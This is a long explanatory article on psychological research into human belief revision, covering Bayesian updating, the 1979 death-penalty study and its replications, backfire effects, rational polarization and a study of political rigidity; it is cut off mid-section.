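# Does willingness to revise beliefs mark good reasoning? The evidence from studies of belief revision

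## What it means to revise a belief and how reasoning ability is measured

Belief revision, which psychologists also call updating, is a change in how strongly a person holds a belief after meeting new information. For example, someone who is fairly sure that a vaccine causes fever might become less sure after reading a large trial that found no such effect. They have revised their belief, even if they still think the vaccine probably causes fever. The trial is disconfirming evidence, meaning information that should lower confidence in a belief. Philosophers and statisticians have worked out how much confidence should fall after such evidence, and psychologists have measured how much people's confidence actually falls.

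A popular view holds that people who change their minds readily are more intelligent than people who don't. The columnist Mark Travers, writing in Psychology Today, called belief updating "one of the clearest behavioral markers of higher intelligence". In testable form, the claim is that people who revise their beliefs when data contradict them also score higher on tests of reasoning. That leaves open how much revision good reasoning requires and what reasoning tests measure.

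### Three predictions about ability

One prediction is that people with more reasoning ability who put in more effort should end up closer to the truth, because weighing a new finding against an old opinion takes both. Misinformation researchers call this the classical reasoning account, as in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*. It holds up well when people have no preferred answer. In the 2025 study *Neural correlates of reduced sensitivity to information about uncertainty during valuation*, older adults valued gambles before and after receiving new information, and those who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning came closer to the mathematically correct revision.

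A rival prediction is that reasoning ability helps people defend what they already think. The best-known evidence comes from Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*. American participants took a short reasoning test and then judged how valid it was as a measure of open-minded, reflective thinking. Kahan told one group that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and told another group that climate sceptics do. Each political side rated the test as more valid when told that its own side scored higher, and the effect was strongest among the people who had scored highest. Kahan argues that people have reason to share their group's beliefs, because doing so signals loyalty, and that better reasoners are more skilled at protecting those beliefs.

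Ability may also make little difference. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) report that almost every thinking error they have studied becomes rarer as intelligence rises. The exception is myside bias, the habit of judging or producing evidence in a way that favours one's existing opinion, which they find to be independent of intelligence.

These predictions differ on the gap between how people treat welcome and unwelcome evidence. If ability helps people follow evidence, the gap should narrow as test scores rise, but if ability helps them defend their existing beliefs, the gap should widen. A gap of constant size would suggest that ability does not matter much. The predictions are not strictly exclusive, because, as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Bayesian or biased?*, able people could come closer to the right answer overall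 and still favour their own side more than others do.

A study can easily fail to separate the strength of people's bias from its direction. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) asked Germans to mark claims about climate and migration as true or false. The correct answer suited the left for half the claims and the right for the other half. Each person's bias score was the difference in accuracy between the two halves. Among the 446 people in the first sample, this score correlated only weakly with education (−0.17) and political knowledge (−0.14), on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Stolp and colleagues take such results as a sign that bias is more than a lack of knowledge. But because the score runs from left-leaning to right-leaning, the weak correlations show that educated people leaned slightly further left, and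 show little about whether they were more or less biased. If education had pushed left-wingers further left and right-wingers further right, as Kahan's account implies, the correlation could also have been near zero.

### How far a belief should move

Bayes' rule treats belief as a matter of degree. A person has some confidence in a claim before seeing the evidence (the prior) and some confidence afterwards (the posterior). The posterior depends on the prior and on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, compared with if it were false.

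The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 on winning has a 7 in 12 chance, to borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003). Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises confidence in the claim and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of 1 means the evidence has no bearing on the claim.

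Suppose two teachers believe that a reading programme raises test scores, one with 60% confidence and the other with 95%. Both read about a trial that found no gain. This result would occur 20% of the time if the programme works and 80% of the time if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 4 and each teacher should divide their prior odds by four.

| | Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior | Fall |
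|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering teacher | 60% | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% | 33 points |
| Convinced teacher | 95% | 19 | 4.75 | 83% | 12 points |

Both teachers have revised correctly, although the wavering teacher has dropped nearly three times as many percentage points and changed sides, while the convinced teacher still thinks the programme works. An onlooker would call the first open-minded and the second stubborn, but both teachers' odds have changed by a factor of four. The LessWrong page *odds technical explanation* explains that equal evidence moves everyone by an equal step on a logarithmic scale of odds.

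People can also revise a belief too far. On this evidence, nobody's belief should fall by more than about 33 points, whatever their starting point. A third teacher who went from 60% to 10% would have treated the trial as 13.5 to 1 against the programme when it was only 4 to 1. If researchers scored the three teachers by points moved, the third would rank highest despite having revised too much. A study that equates more movement with better reasoning will therefore give high scores for gullibility as well as for good judgment.

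It can also be correct to barely change a belief. The 2025 article *When Rituals Fail* applies Bayes' rule to people who believe in a ritual's power and then watch it fail. Their confidence should always drop, but if it began very high, the drop may be too small to notice. The same trial would lower a teacher's confidence from 99% to only 96%.

Bayes' rule does not settle how confident a person should be before seeing the evidence (their "prior"), so someone can apply it correctly from an absurd starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that subjective Bayesians accept any internally consistent prior, while objective Bayesians also want priors free from bias, which roughly means spreading confidence evenly unless there is a reason not to.

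The rule also does not determine how strong a piece of evidence is. The convinced teacher might think the trial sloppy and put the ratio at 1 to 1.5, in which case confidence should fall only to 93%. This criticism could be honest or an excuse, and the arithmetic would be the same. If the teacher accepted an equally sloppy trial that favoured the programme, that would show that the criticism was an excuse. The teacher would be engaging in motivated reasoning, which means processing information so as to reach a conclusion one wants. Experimenters can prevent this by fixing the strength of the evidence themselves and telling participants what it is.

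### Four things that studies measure

Not all studies of open-mindedness measure belief revision. Many use questionnaire items such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", and people score higher if they disagree. These questionnaires are easy to run and measure what people endorse, but they cannot show what the same people do when evidence challenges an opinion they care about. Stanovich and Toplak, who have spent 25 years building such scales, acknowledge this. They argue that to learn how people treat evidence on a contested issue, researchers have to confront a person with evidence against a specific belief that person holds.

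Other studies ask people to judge the quality of evidence, as Kahan did, but people who rate a study as poor may still revise their beliefs in response to it. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda showed participants research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research more harshly than men did, and more harshly than women who drank little. They also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk, so Kunda would have been wrong to conclude from the ratings alone that they had dismissed the evidence.

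Some studies instead observe which evidence people seek. In one part of a 2006 study by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, participants could choose whether to read arguments for or against a policy. The 2025 study *The effects of ideology and cognitive reflection on evidence gathering behavior* examined which data people ask for. Its hypothesis was that reflective people would turn down data such as a bare count of immunised people, because a count without a comparison is weak evidence of what a vaccine does. Seeking good evidence is part of good reasoning, but someone can seek it diligently and still not revise their beliefs.

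Only the remaining kind of study measures revision itself, by asking people what they believe before and after they see the evidence. In the 2024 experiment *Thinking about Believing*, participants gave their views on human gene editing, read a passage that opposed those views, and gave their views again. Before answering the second time, some considered how the passage fitted with what they believed, and others considered its grammar. Even with this design, researchers have to decide what counts as a change of mind. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025) separates people who became less certain from people who switched sides, and warns that anyone who starts near one end of a scale has more room to move towards the other.

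### Ability and disposition

Cognitive ability is what intelligence tests measure. One part of it is fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without learned knowledge. A typical test of it shows a grid of patterns with one piece missing. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) notes that fluid intelligence correlates with tests of rational thinking but leaves open whether the two are distinct. Numeracy is the narrower skill of understanding and using numbers. A numeracy test might ask how many people in 1,000 will catch a disease if the risk is 10%. Numeracy matters here because much contrary evidence comes as percentages and tables.

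A thinking disposition is how a person tends to think, as opposed to how well they can think. Stanovich and Toplak count working memory and perceptual speed among the capacities behind intelligence. Their examples of dispositions include collecting information before making up one's mind and matching the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence. The difference shows when nobody points out a problem to solve. A student can define "control group" correctly in an exam, then read about a miracle diet that evening without wondering how people who ate normally did. Dispositions also differ from abilities in that more is not always better, since someone who never stops collecting information can't reach a decision.

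The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) measures a mix of reasoning ability and willingness to think. It consists of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but the answer is five. Psychologists often use the CRT to measure analytic thinking, meaning the tendency to stop and check an intuition, but getting the answer also takes some ability. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026), CRT scores had a correlation of 0.62 with scores on a 16-item intelligence test. So when high scorers on the CRT revise their beliefs well, researchers can't tell from the CRT alone whether those people were more willing to think or better at it. To find out, researchers must also give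 an intelligence test and compare people who did equally well on it.

### Reading the results

Most findings in this field are correlations (*r*), which run from −1 to 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. For the CRT and the intelligence test that share is 38%, which is high by the standards of psychology. In the gambling study the correlation was −0.38. Because the outcome was distance from the correct revision, the minus sign means that higher scores went with revisions closer to the correct one. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation. If both measures follow a bell curve, a person who is above average on one then has about a 56% chance of being above average on the other, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated.

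A standardised slope (β) is a similar measure for analyses with several predictors. It gives the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Effects often look smaller when converted back into ordinary units. PsyPost's *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?* reports that a difference of one standard deviation in conservatism or political extremism was associated with a difference of under 1.5 points in how much people updated their beliefs, on a 200-point scale.

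Researchers compare two groups using *d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and a *d* of 0.8 is large. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so these would be gaps of three and twelve IQ points. Even when *d* is 0.8, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group only about 71% of the time.

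Weak correlations need careful interpretation because unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are. The bias score that Stolp and colleagues devised had a reliability of 0.65 (1 would mean no measurement noise), and their political knowledge quiz had a reliability of 0.67. With those figures, the observed correlation would be only about two thirds of the true one, so their −0.14 might reflect a true correlation of about −0.21. That is still weak, but this kind of noise always makes the results look closer to the prediction that ability makes little difference.

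Able people may know more about a topic and hold firmer opinions on it from the start. If so, Bayes' rule requires them to move fewer percentage points than others in response to the same evidence, and a study that correlates ability with points moved would wrongly make them look closed-minded.

Finally, some apparent revision is noise. People's confidence ratings vary from one occasion to the next, and an unusually high rating is more likely to be above a person's usual level than below it. The next rating will therefore tend to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose the average confidence in a group is 60%, and first and second ratings have the same spread and correlate at 0.8. People who first answered 90% will on average answer 84% the second time, even if they learn nothing in between. If they see contrary evidence between the two ratings, that six-point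 drop will look like open-mindedness. With a correlation of only 0.5, the spurious drop would be fifteen points. Careless answering lowers the correlation, so a careless group can appear more willing to revise than a careful one, and carelessness may well go with low scores on reasoning tests.

Researchers can measure how much belief ratings change without new evidence by having a comparison group rate the belief twice and see no evidence. Tappin and colleagues, who scored partisans against Bayes' rule, reran their experiment with the evidence hidden. Any change between the two ratings could then come only from chance and regression to the mean, so they could check whether their result depended on such changes.

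## The capital punishment experiment and the search for backfire effects

The best-known experiment on belief revision had no comparison group of that kind. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Both sides then reported holding their original view more strongly than before. The result led to decades of work in psychology, political science and public health, and many scholars came to expect that contrary evidence would entrench people's opinions.

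### What the students read and what they reported

Lord and colleagues asked 151 Stanford undergraduates in class whether they favoured the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime and whether they thought the research supported their view. They then picked 48 students with strong and consistent views, 24 in favour and 24 against.

Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which result, and which result came first, so that neither method nor order could explain why one side preferred a particular study.

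Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reran the experiment with lightly updated versions of these texts. In their version of the comparison between neighbouring states, the state with the death penalty had the higher murder rate in eight of ten pairs. Readers on either side could find some support in the text. Critics complained that a different ten pairs might have given the opposite result, and the imaginary researchers replied that they had tried a different set and found the same pattern in seven of ten.

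The students in the 1979 experiment read about each study in two stages. They first saw a card with only the result and rated how much it had changed their views on a scale from −8 to 8. Then they read about the method, along with the criticisms and replies. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining their ratings, and reported their change of view again.

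| Average rating, −8 to 8 | Supporters (24) | Opponents (24) |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty, both studies | 1.5 | −1.7 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters, both studies | 1.4 | −1.8 |

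Opponents were not very impressed even by the study that supported their view, which they rated at about zero, but they rated the other study about two points lower.

When the students had seen only the result cards, both sides reported moving in the direction of each finding. The card that reported deterrence made supporters 1.3 points more favourable to the death penalty and opponents 0.4 points more favourable. The card that reported no deterrence made supporters 0.7 points less favourable and opponents 0.9 points less favourable. After reading the methods and criticisms, students reported moving against findings that contradicted their views. Opponents said that the study finding deterrence had left them 0.9 points more opposed, and supporters said that the study finding none had left them 0.7 points more in favour.

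### Rating evidence, changing a belief and noticing the change

Biased assimilation means rating welcome evidence as better than unwelcome evidence of the same quality. Attitude polarization means that people who disagree move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Lord and colleagues reported both, but people can rate evidence unfairly and still follow it, as the heavy coffee drinkers in Kunda's 1987 experiment did. In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), Kunda argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can find a justification that seems reasonable. On this view, a coffee drinker who finds fault with a study still has to give it some weight unless the faults are serious enough.

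Under Bayes' rule, if the study finding deterrence has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 and the study finding none has a ratio of 1 to 4, the two multiply to 1 and nobody's belief should change. The psychologist Stephanie Anglin similarly says in Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025) that two studies with opposing findings probably wouldn't change her own beliefs. So the students were not wrong to keep their original opinions, and any mistake they made was in becoming more extreme.

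It is not clear that the students' views became more extreme. The evidence is that the students said so, but people can report a change accurately only if they remember what they used to think. The psychologists Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams tested how well people remember their earlier beliefs. They recorded students' beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children, and later had them read a one-sided text on the subject. The students then stated their current belief and tried to recall their earlier one. Jarrett (2017) explains in *We’re surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change* that people tended to underestimate how far the text had swayed them, because they remembered their old belief as closer to the new one than it was.

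According to UCLA Anderson Review's *People say they’d change their minds, but they mostly don’t*, the economists Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton found that Americans across the political spectrum said contrary information would change their beliefs, but it did not. This result counts against the idea that people follow evidence, and it also shows that people's own accounts of their open-mindedness can be unreliable.

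Later researchers who repeated the 1979 experiment therefore began measuring attitudes before and after people saw the evidence. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found substantial biased assimilation, along with polarization in the attitude changes that people reported. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes before and after has found polarization. Individuals may still polarize when the group average does not. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization, in which someone moves from a moderate position to an extreme one, occurs but is infrequent. They distinguished it from articulating a position, in which someone with no particular view forms one. They also suspected that people's attitudes changed because they thought about the issue, with or without the evidence.

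### The same experiment with comparison groups

Every student in the 1979 study saw the same mixture of evidence, so even better measurement could not show how their views would have changed if they had seen something else. To show how much this matters, Guess and Coppock first copied the original design exactly. Among 118 people who read one study on each side, supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that agreed with them 3.2 points higher than the other, and opponents rated the one that agreed with them 2.8 points higher. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points further in favour, and opponents 3.1 points further against. This replicated the original result, with larger shifts.

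But those 118 people were one of six groups. Guess and Coppock had randomly assigned 686 people (the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*) to groups that read different pairs of reports. Each report found that the death penalty deters crime, that it increases crime, or nothing conclusive. Participants stated their beliefs on a seven-point scale beforehand and again at the end. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups could show the effect of the evidence itself.

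Among both supporters and opponents, reading two reports in favour of deterrence rather than two against raised belief in deterrence by about one point. Unwelcome reports had the larger effect in both groups. Each report against deterrence lowered supporters' belief by 0.36 points, while each report in favour raised it by only 0.12. Opponents' belief rose by 0.31 points for each report in favour and fell by 0.20 for each report against. Supporters started near the top of the scale and had more room to go down, so this does not mean that people prefer evidence against their side. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they refused to take in such evidence.

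Opinions about the policy moved less than beliefs about the facts. Replacing two reports against with two in favour raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among its supporters and 0.23 among its opponents. The opponents' figure combines two small effects, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from zero. Opponents may have objections unrelated to deterrence, such as the risk of executing an innocent person. If so, they could revise their belief about deterrence and reasonably keep their opinion of the policy. Researchers who asked only about the policy would miss that revision.

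Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments. In one, 2,122 people from a nationally representative American sample saw graphs that supported the case for gun control, graphs that undermined it, or nothing. This study took place shortly after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016, when feelings about the issue were running high. In the other, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage, and the comparison group saw one video from each side. The table gives the effect of unwelcome evidence, adjusted for people's backgrounds and, in the last two experiments, for their starting views.

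| Topic | Who saw it | Effect of the unwelcome evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | Supporters of stricter laws | Support fell by 7 percentage points |
| Gun control | Opponents of stricter laws | Support rose by 2 points (could be chance) |
| Minimum wage | People wanting a higher wage | Preferred hourly wage fell by $1.70 |
| Minimum wage | People wanting a lower wage | Preferred hourly wage rose by $0.60 (weak evidence) |
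| Death penalty | Supporters | Belief in deterrence fell by 0.36 points per report |
| Death penalty | Opponents | Belief in deterrence rose by 0.31 points per report |

Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant. On the minimum wage and the death penalty, the effects were still there at least ten days later, though somewhat smaller.

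On a broader index of gun-control opinions, the evidence had almost no effect on anyone. Among people who thought gun control unimportant, evidence against it was associated with slightly more support on that index, a possible backfire effect, but the estimate did not survive a correction for the number of subgroups tested. Preferred minimum wages varied more among people who watched opposing videos by two older presenters than among people who watched neutral ones (standard deviations of $4.28 and $2.77). Some viewers may have moved the wrong way, or some may have moved further than others.

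Guess and Coppock acknowledge that average effects cannot rule out a minority who moved away from the evidence. They also suspect that evidence might push people apart in settings where the two sides routinely insult each other, which does not happen when someone reads a study alone at a computer. Researchers have since used 2022 data to estimate the size of the minority who moved away from the evidence.

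### Evidence that all points one way

Anglin made a different change to the design. In a 2019 study, she gave online participants summaries of invented research that all pointed the same way, for or against their view, on religion, gun control or the death penalty. Their beliefs shifted towards the evidence, which surprised Anglin so much that she first checked whether she had miscoded the data. She suspects that researchers looking for bias had been giving people evidence too weak to change anyone's mind. Her 2025 article with three former students covers further studies, run between 2019 and 2021, on the death penalty, gun control and whether video games cause aggression. Beliefs again shifted towards the evidence, and in many cases the change was still there the next day.

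Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2025), in *When the Shot Backfires*, consider this conclusion premature. They object that Anglin's topics may not have threatened anyone personally, and that asking people the same obvious question before and after the reading lets them guess what the researcher wants. The second objection applies to many studies of belief revision, including those that correct the 1979 measurement problem.

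In their own two experiments, with 1,576 participants in total, they tried to avoid both problems. Participants thought the study was about their preferences in science communication. They read research abstracts that either all reported that violent video games increase aggression or all reported no effect, and the researchers tracked their beliefs with a less obvious task. People who played such games little or not at all shifted their beliefs towards what they had read. Among those who read that the games increase aggression, heavy players went on believing that they don't, and very heavy players came to believe that the games reduce it.

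This is a backfire effect, and the study's design deals with several weaknesses of earlier work. Seetahul and Greitemeyer explain it as distancing, in which people who feel accused move away from the accuser's position. The evidence for the reversal comes from one end of a continuous scale of playing time, where an estimate can depend heavily on the shape of the line that researchers fit to everyone else. It is less surprising that heavy players below that extreme did not change their beliefs. Someone who had played for years without becoming violent would have a firm prior, although that experience would be weak evidence about players in general.

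### The rise and decline of the backfire effect

A backfire effect, also called a backlash or boomerang, occurs when contrary evidence makes a person hold the original belief more strongly. Unlike polarization, it can appear in a single group, in response to evidence that points only one way. Sociologists noticed it long before 1979. In 1944, Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues, who studied how Americans chose a presidential candidate, described voters who resented what they read or heard and moved the opposite way.

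The modern version of the backfire effect comes from a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, *When Corrections Fail*. Participants read mock news articles containing a misleading claim, and some of the articles also corrected it. One article concerned weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, which American inspectors had failed to find after the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who read the correction became more convinced that inspectors had found such weapons. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) points out that if this were typical, correcting false news could be worse than doing nothing.

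The sample was small for so broad a conclusion. *5 Things You Should Know About the "Backfire Effect"*, from Graph Paper Diaries, reports 130 college students, a quarter of them conservative. If half of those roughly 33 conservatives read the correction, the backfire finding rests on the answers of about 16 students. They answered while the Iraq War dominated the news, on a campus where they were a minority.

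The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a larger scale. An early version of *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) covered 36 issues and found a backfire on only one. The published version, as the blog The NESS reports, had 10,100 participants and covered 52 issues. It found no correction that made people believe the false claim more, even though Wood and Porter had chosen polarizing issues where a backfire seemed likely. Flynn and Li's explanation, in a summary for the Institute for Public Relations, is that most people avoid the mental effort of arguing against a correction, and survey participants have little reason to make that effort.

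Partisans moved toward the facts whichever side a correction favoured, but they still moved further when it favoured their own. In a 2016 interview with Poynter, a journalism institute, the researchers said that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. Most theories of motivated reasoning predict this difference, which can arise without anyone moving away from the facts.

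Other well-known backfire effects have also failed to replicate. An influential study found that white Americans became more favourable to the death penalty after learning that it disproportionately affects African Americans. In *Revisiting white backlash*, Butler, Nyhan and colleagues repeated the experiment online and then with a nationally representative sample, and could not reproduce the result. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) summarises a 2020 review of the wider literature by the psychologist Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues, and lists fifteen studies that found no backfire. Some of the reported backfires may have been regression to the mean, which can look like a backfire when there is no comparison group.

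Some evidence for the effect remains. Nyhan and colleagues reported in 2014 that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were wary of them less willing to vaccinate, and Nyhan and Reifler found the same pattern in 2015 with the flu vaccine. Both results concern people's intentions, and someone can accept that a vaccine is safe and then think of other reasons to avoid it.

Nyhan no longer thinks the backfire effect is an important reason why false beliefs last. In a 2021 review, *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, he wrote that other researchers and the media had exaggerated how widely the 2010 finding applied. He concluded that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, but that these gains tend to fade or be overwhelmed by more congenial claims from politicians and the media.

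### When polarization could be reasonable

Even where people do polarize, some philosophers and psychologists deny that this shows bad reasoning. Thomas Kelly defended this view in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). Nobody has time to check everything, so it makes sense to focus on surprising results. A chemist will check the instrument after a reading that contradicts everything known about a substance, but not after an expected one. People who look harder for flaws also find more of them, and a real flaw is a good reason to trust a study less.

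Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and thought of more ways to refute them. This fits the 1979 results, in which students reported that their views had moved against a study's finding only after they read about its methods and criticisms of it.

Scrutiny of this kind can widen a disagreement even when everyone follows Bayes' rule. Suppose that one reader is 70% confident that the death penalty deters murder and another is 30% confident. Both read one study that supports deterrence, with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, and one that counts against it, with a ratio of 1 to 4. Each checks only the unwelcome study and finds a real weakness that reduces the strength of its evidence to 1.5 to 1. For the believer, the combined evidence now favours deterrence by 4 to 1.5, and confidence rises to 86%. For the sceptic, it counts against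 deterrence by the same ratio, and confidence falls to 14%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 72.

Both readers know they checked only one of the studies, but they have ignored this. If a careful search found a weakness in that one, it might well have found one in the other. A believer who expects the welcome study to prove equally weak should count it at 1.5 to 1 as well. The two studies then cancel out, and confidence stays at 70%. Kelly thinks that people who are aware of their selective scrutiny have to allow for it. His defence is therefore strongest for people who don't know they do this, and weaker for anyone who has read about the 1979 experiment. It also fits that experiment imperfectly, because Lord and colleagues supplied criticisms of both studies.

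Kevin Dorst, in *Rational Polarization* (2023), adds that searching for flaws gives lopsided information. Someone who finds a flaw knows it is there, but someone who finds none can't be sure whether the study is sound or they missed something, so their trust in it should rise only a little. Dorst argues that people who search this way can predict which way their beliefs will drift and still reason well at each step. The standard Bayesian picture rules this out, because someone who expects the evidence to make them more confident should already be more confident. Dorst's argument depends on people being unsure what their own evidence supports, which the standard picture also rules out.

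A different defence is that readers can legitimately use their beliefs about the world to judge a study's quality. Anyone would distrust a study that found smoking prevents lung cancer. Suppose a reader thinks a new study has a 50% chance of being sound, and that sound studies reach the right answer 80% of the time and unsound ones 50% of the time. The study finds that the death penalty does not deter.

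| | Reader 95% sure that it deters | Reader 5% sure that it deters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the study is sound, after reading | 32% | 61% |
| Confidence in deterrence, after reading | 91% | 3% |

The two readers would rate the study very differently, although both started with the same view of its quality and applied the same rule. So the difference in ratings that Lord and colleagues found does not by itself show bias. But both readers would become less confident in deterrence, and if they then read an equally credible study with the opposite result, both would return to exactly their original level of confidence. This reasoning can justify biased assimilation and small revisions, but not a shift in belief in the direction opposite to the evidence.

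Two people can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about what the evidence means. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), by Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, explains when this can happen. Suppose a newspaper accuses a minister of corruption. One reader, 60% sure that the minister is honest, thinks that the paper's owner goes after ministers who refuse his bribes, so an honest minister is twice as likely to be accused as a corrupt one. Another reader, 40% sure that the minister is honest, thinks that the paper is accurate, so a corrupt minister is twice as likely to be accused as an honest one. If both apply Bayes' rule correctly, the accusation leaves the first reader 75% sure that the minister is honest and the second 25% sure.

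The economists Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that the polarization in the 1979 experiment is also consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence. Guess and Coppock accept that Bayes' rule allows polarization, and even backlash, if people differ enough about how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, but it is not obvious what that disagreement would be in the death penalty case. A supporter could say that states adopt the death penalty because they already have many murders, so a high murder rate there proves little. That is a good reason to give the study a likelihood ratio close to 1. To become more confident, the supporter would have to think the study's result was more likely if the death penalty deters murder than if it does not, and the students had no apparent reason to think so.

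These arguments make it harder to infer irrationality from a pattern in group averages. Tappin (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, reaches a similar conclusion about evidence that critics had used to argue that ordinary belief formation does not follow Bayes' rule. But the defences all concern evidence that is surprising or that people interpret differently, not evidence that is merely unwelcome. Kunda's coffee drinkers could have defended their harsh ratings if they had special reason to doubt the link with disease, but not by saying they wanted it to be false. Kelly's defence also assumes that people find real flaws, which takes skill. If it is right, polarization should be greatest among people who are good with numbers, an idea that Kahan and others have tested with invented gun-control data.

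## The measure of rigidity that rival researchers agreed on

Since Theodor Adorno's *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950) traced political beliefs to personality, political psychologists have argued about who is least willing to revise their beliefs. Many think conservatives are more rigid than liberals. *The Role of Flexibility in the Formation and Maintenance of Extreme Beliefs* cites a meta-analysis of 133,796 people in 14 countries, in which conservatives scored higher on dogmatism and on the need for certainty. Other researchers think people across the political spectrum resist information that threatens their group, and still others think the rigid people are those at both extremes.

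The dispute lasted partly because the camps measured different things. One review counted 25 conceptions of rigidity. Some popular tests also favoured one side, because dogmatism questionnaires often include political items.

### One measure out of 44

Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the matter in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study that they all accept as a fair test before anyone sees the results. The team included people who had published in support of each view, and a moderator who had not published in support of any of them analysed the data.

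The adversaries listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity, including questionnaires on intellectual humility and tests of which information people choose to read. Each adversary independently rated how well every measure captured rigidity and whether it was mixed up with ideology. They then met and threw out any measure that even one of them thought flawed, which left only belief revision in response to evidence.

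They still needed claims and sources that did not favour one side. In a pretest, 2,012 Americans rated the accuracy of statements drawn from 26 pairs, each with opposing claims on one topic, and the trustworthiness of people and organisations drawn from a list of 46. The team kept pairs in which conservatives tended to believe one statement and liberals the other, and only those sources that both sides trusted about equally, such as certain universities. The main experiment used four of the pairs.

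| Topic | Claim that suits the left | Claim that suits the right |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Social liberals score higher on IQ tests than social conservatives | Fiscal conservatives score higher on IQ tests than fiscal liberals |
| Economy | The US economy does better under Democratic presidents | State economies do better under Republican governors |
| Presidents | Donald Trump is uniquely simple-minded among presidents | Joe Biden is uniquely simple-minded among presidents |
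| Intolerance | Republicans are less tolerant of other ethnic groups | Democrats are less tolerant of other political views |

Each participant saw one claim from each pair, chosen at random, and rated its accuracy from 0 to 100. They then read evidence for the claim and rated the claim again. The score was the second rating minus the first, so a positive score meant a move towards the evidence and a low score counted as rigidity. In the first study, the evidence was one sentence stating that researchers at a named university had found the claim to be true. In the second, it looked like a blog post and gave more detail. A computer error removed the intelligence pair from the second study. The team also recruited extra people for that study who called themselves very liberal or very conservative.

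| | First study (early 2022) | Second study (summer 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 2,455 | 3,726 |
| Moved towards the evidence, by topic | 58–68% | 54–67% |
| Did not move | 11–24% | 22–35% |
| Moved away from it | 18–25% | 11–17% |
| Average shift, liberals | 20.43 points | 14.69 points |
| Average shift, conservatives | 17.73 points | 12.83 points |
| Change in shift per standard deviation of conservatism | −1.47 points | −0.67 points |
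| Change in shift per standard deviation of extremism | −1.41 points | −1.24 points |

On every topic, most people moved towards the evidence. The evidence may really have backfired for some of the minority who moved away, but a change from 50 to 47 was enough to count as moving away, and the studies had no comparison group who rated the claims twice without seeing evidence.

### How large the differences were

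Liberals moved about two to three points further than conservatives, a *d* of 0.11 in the first study and 0.10 in the second. At that effect size, a randomly chosen liberal would have moved further than a randomly chosen conservative about 53% of the time.

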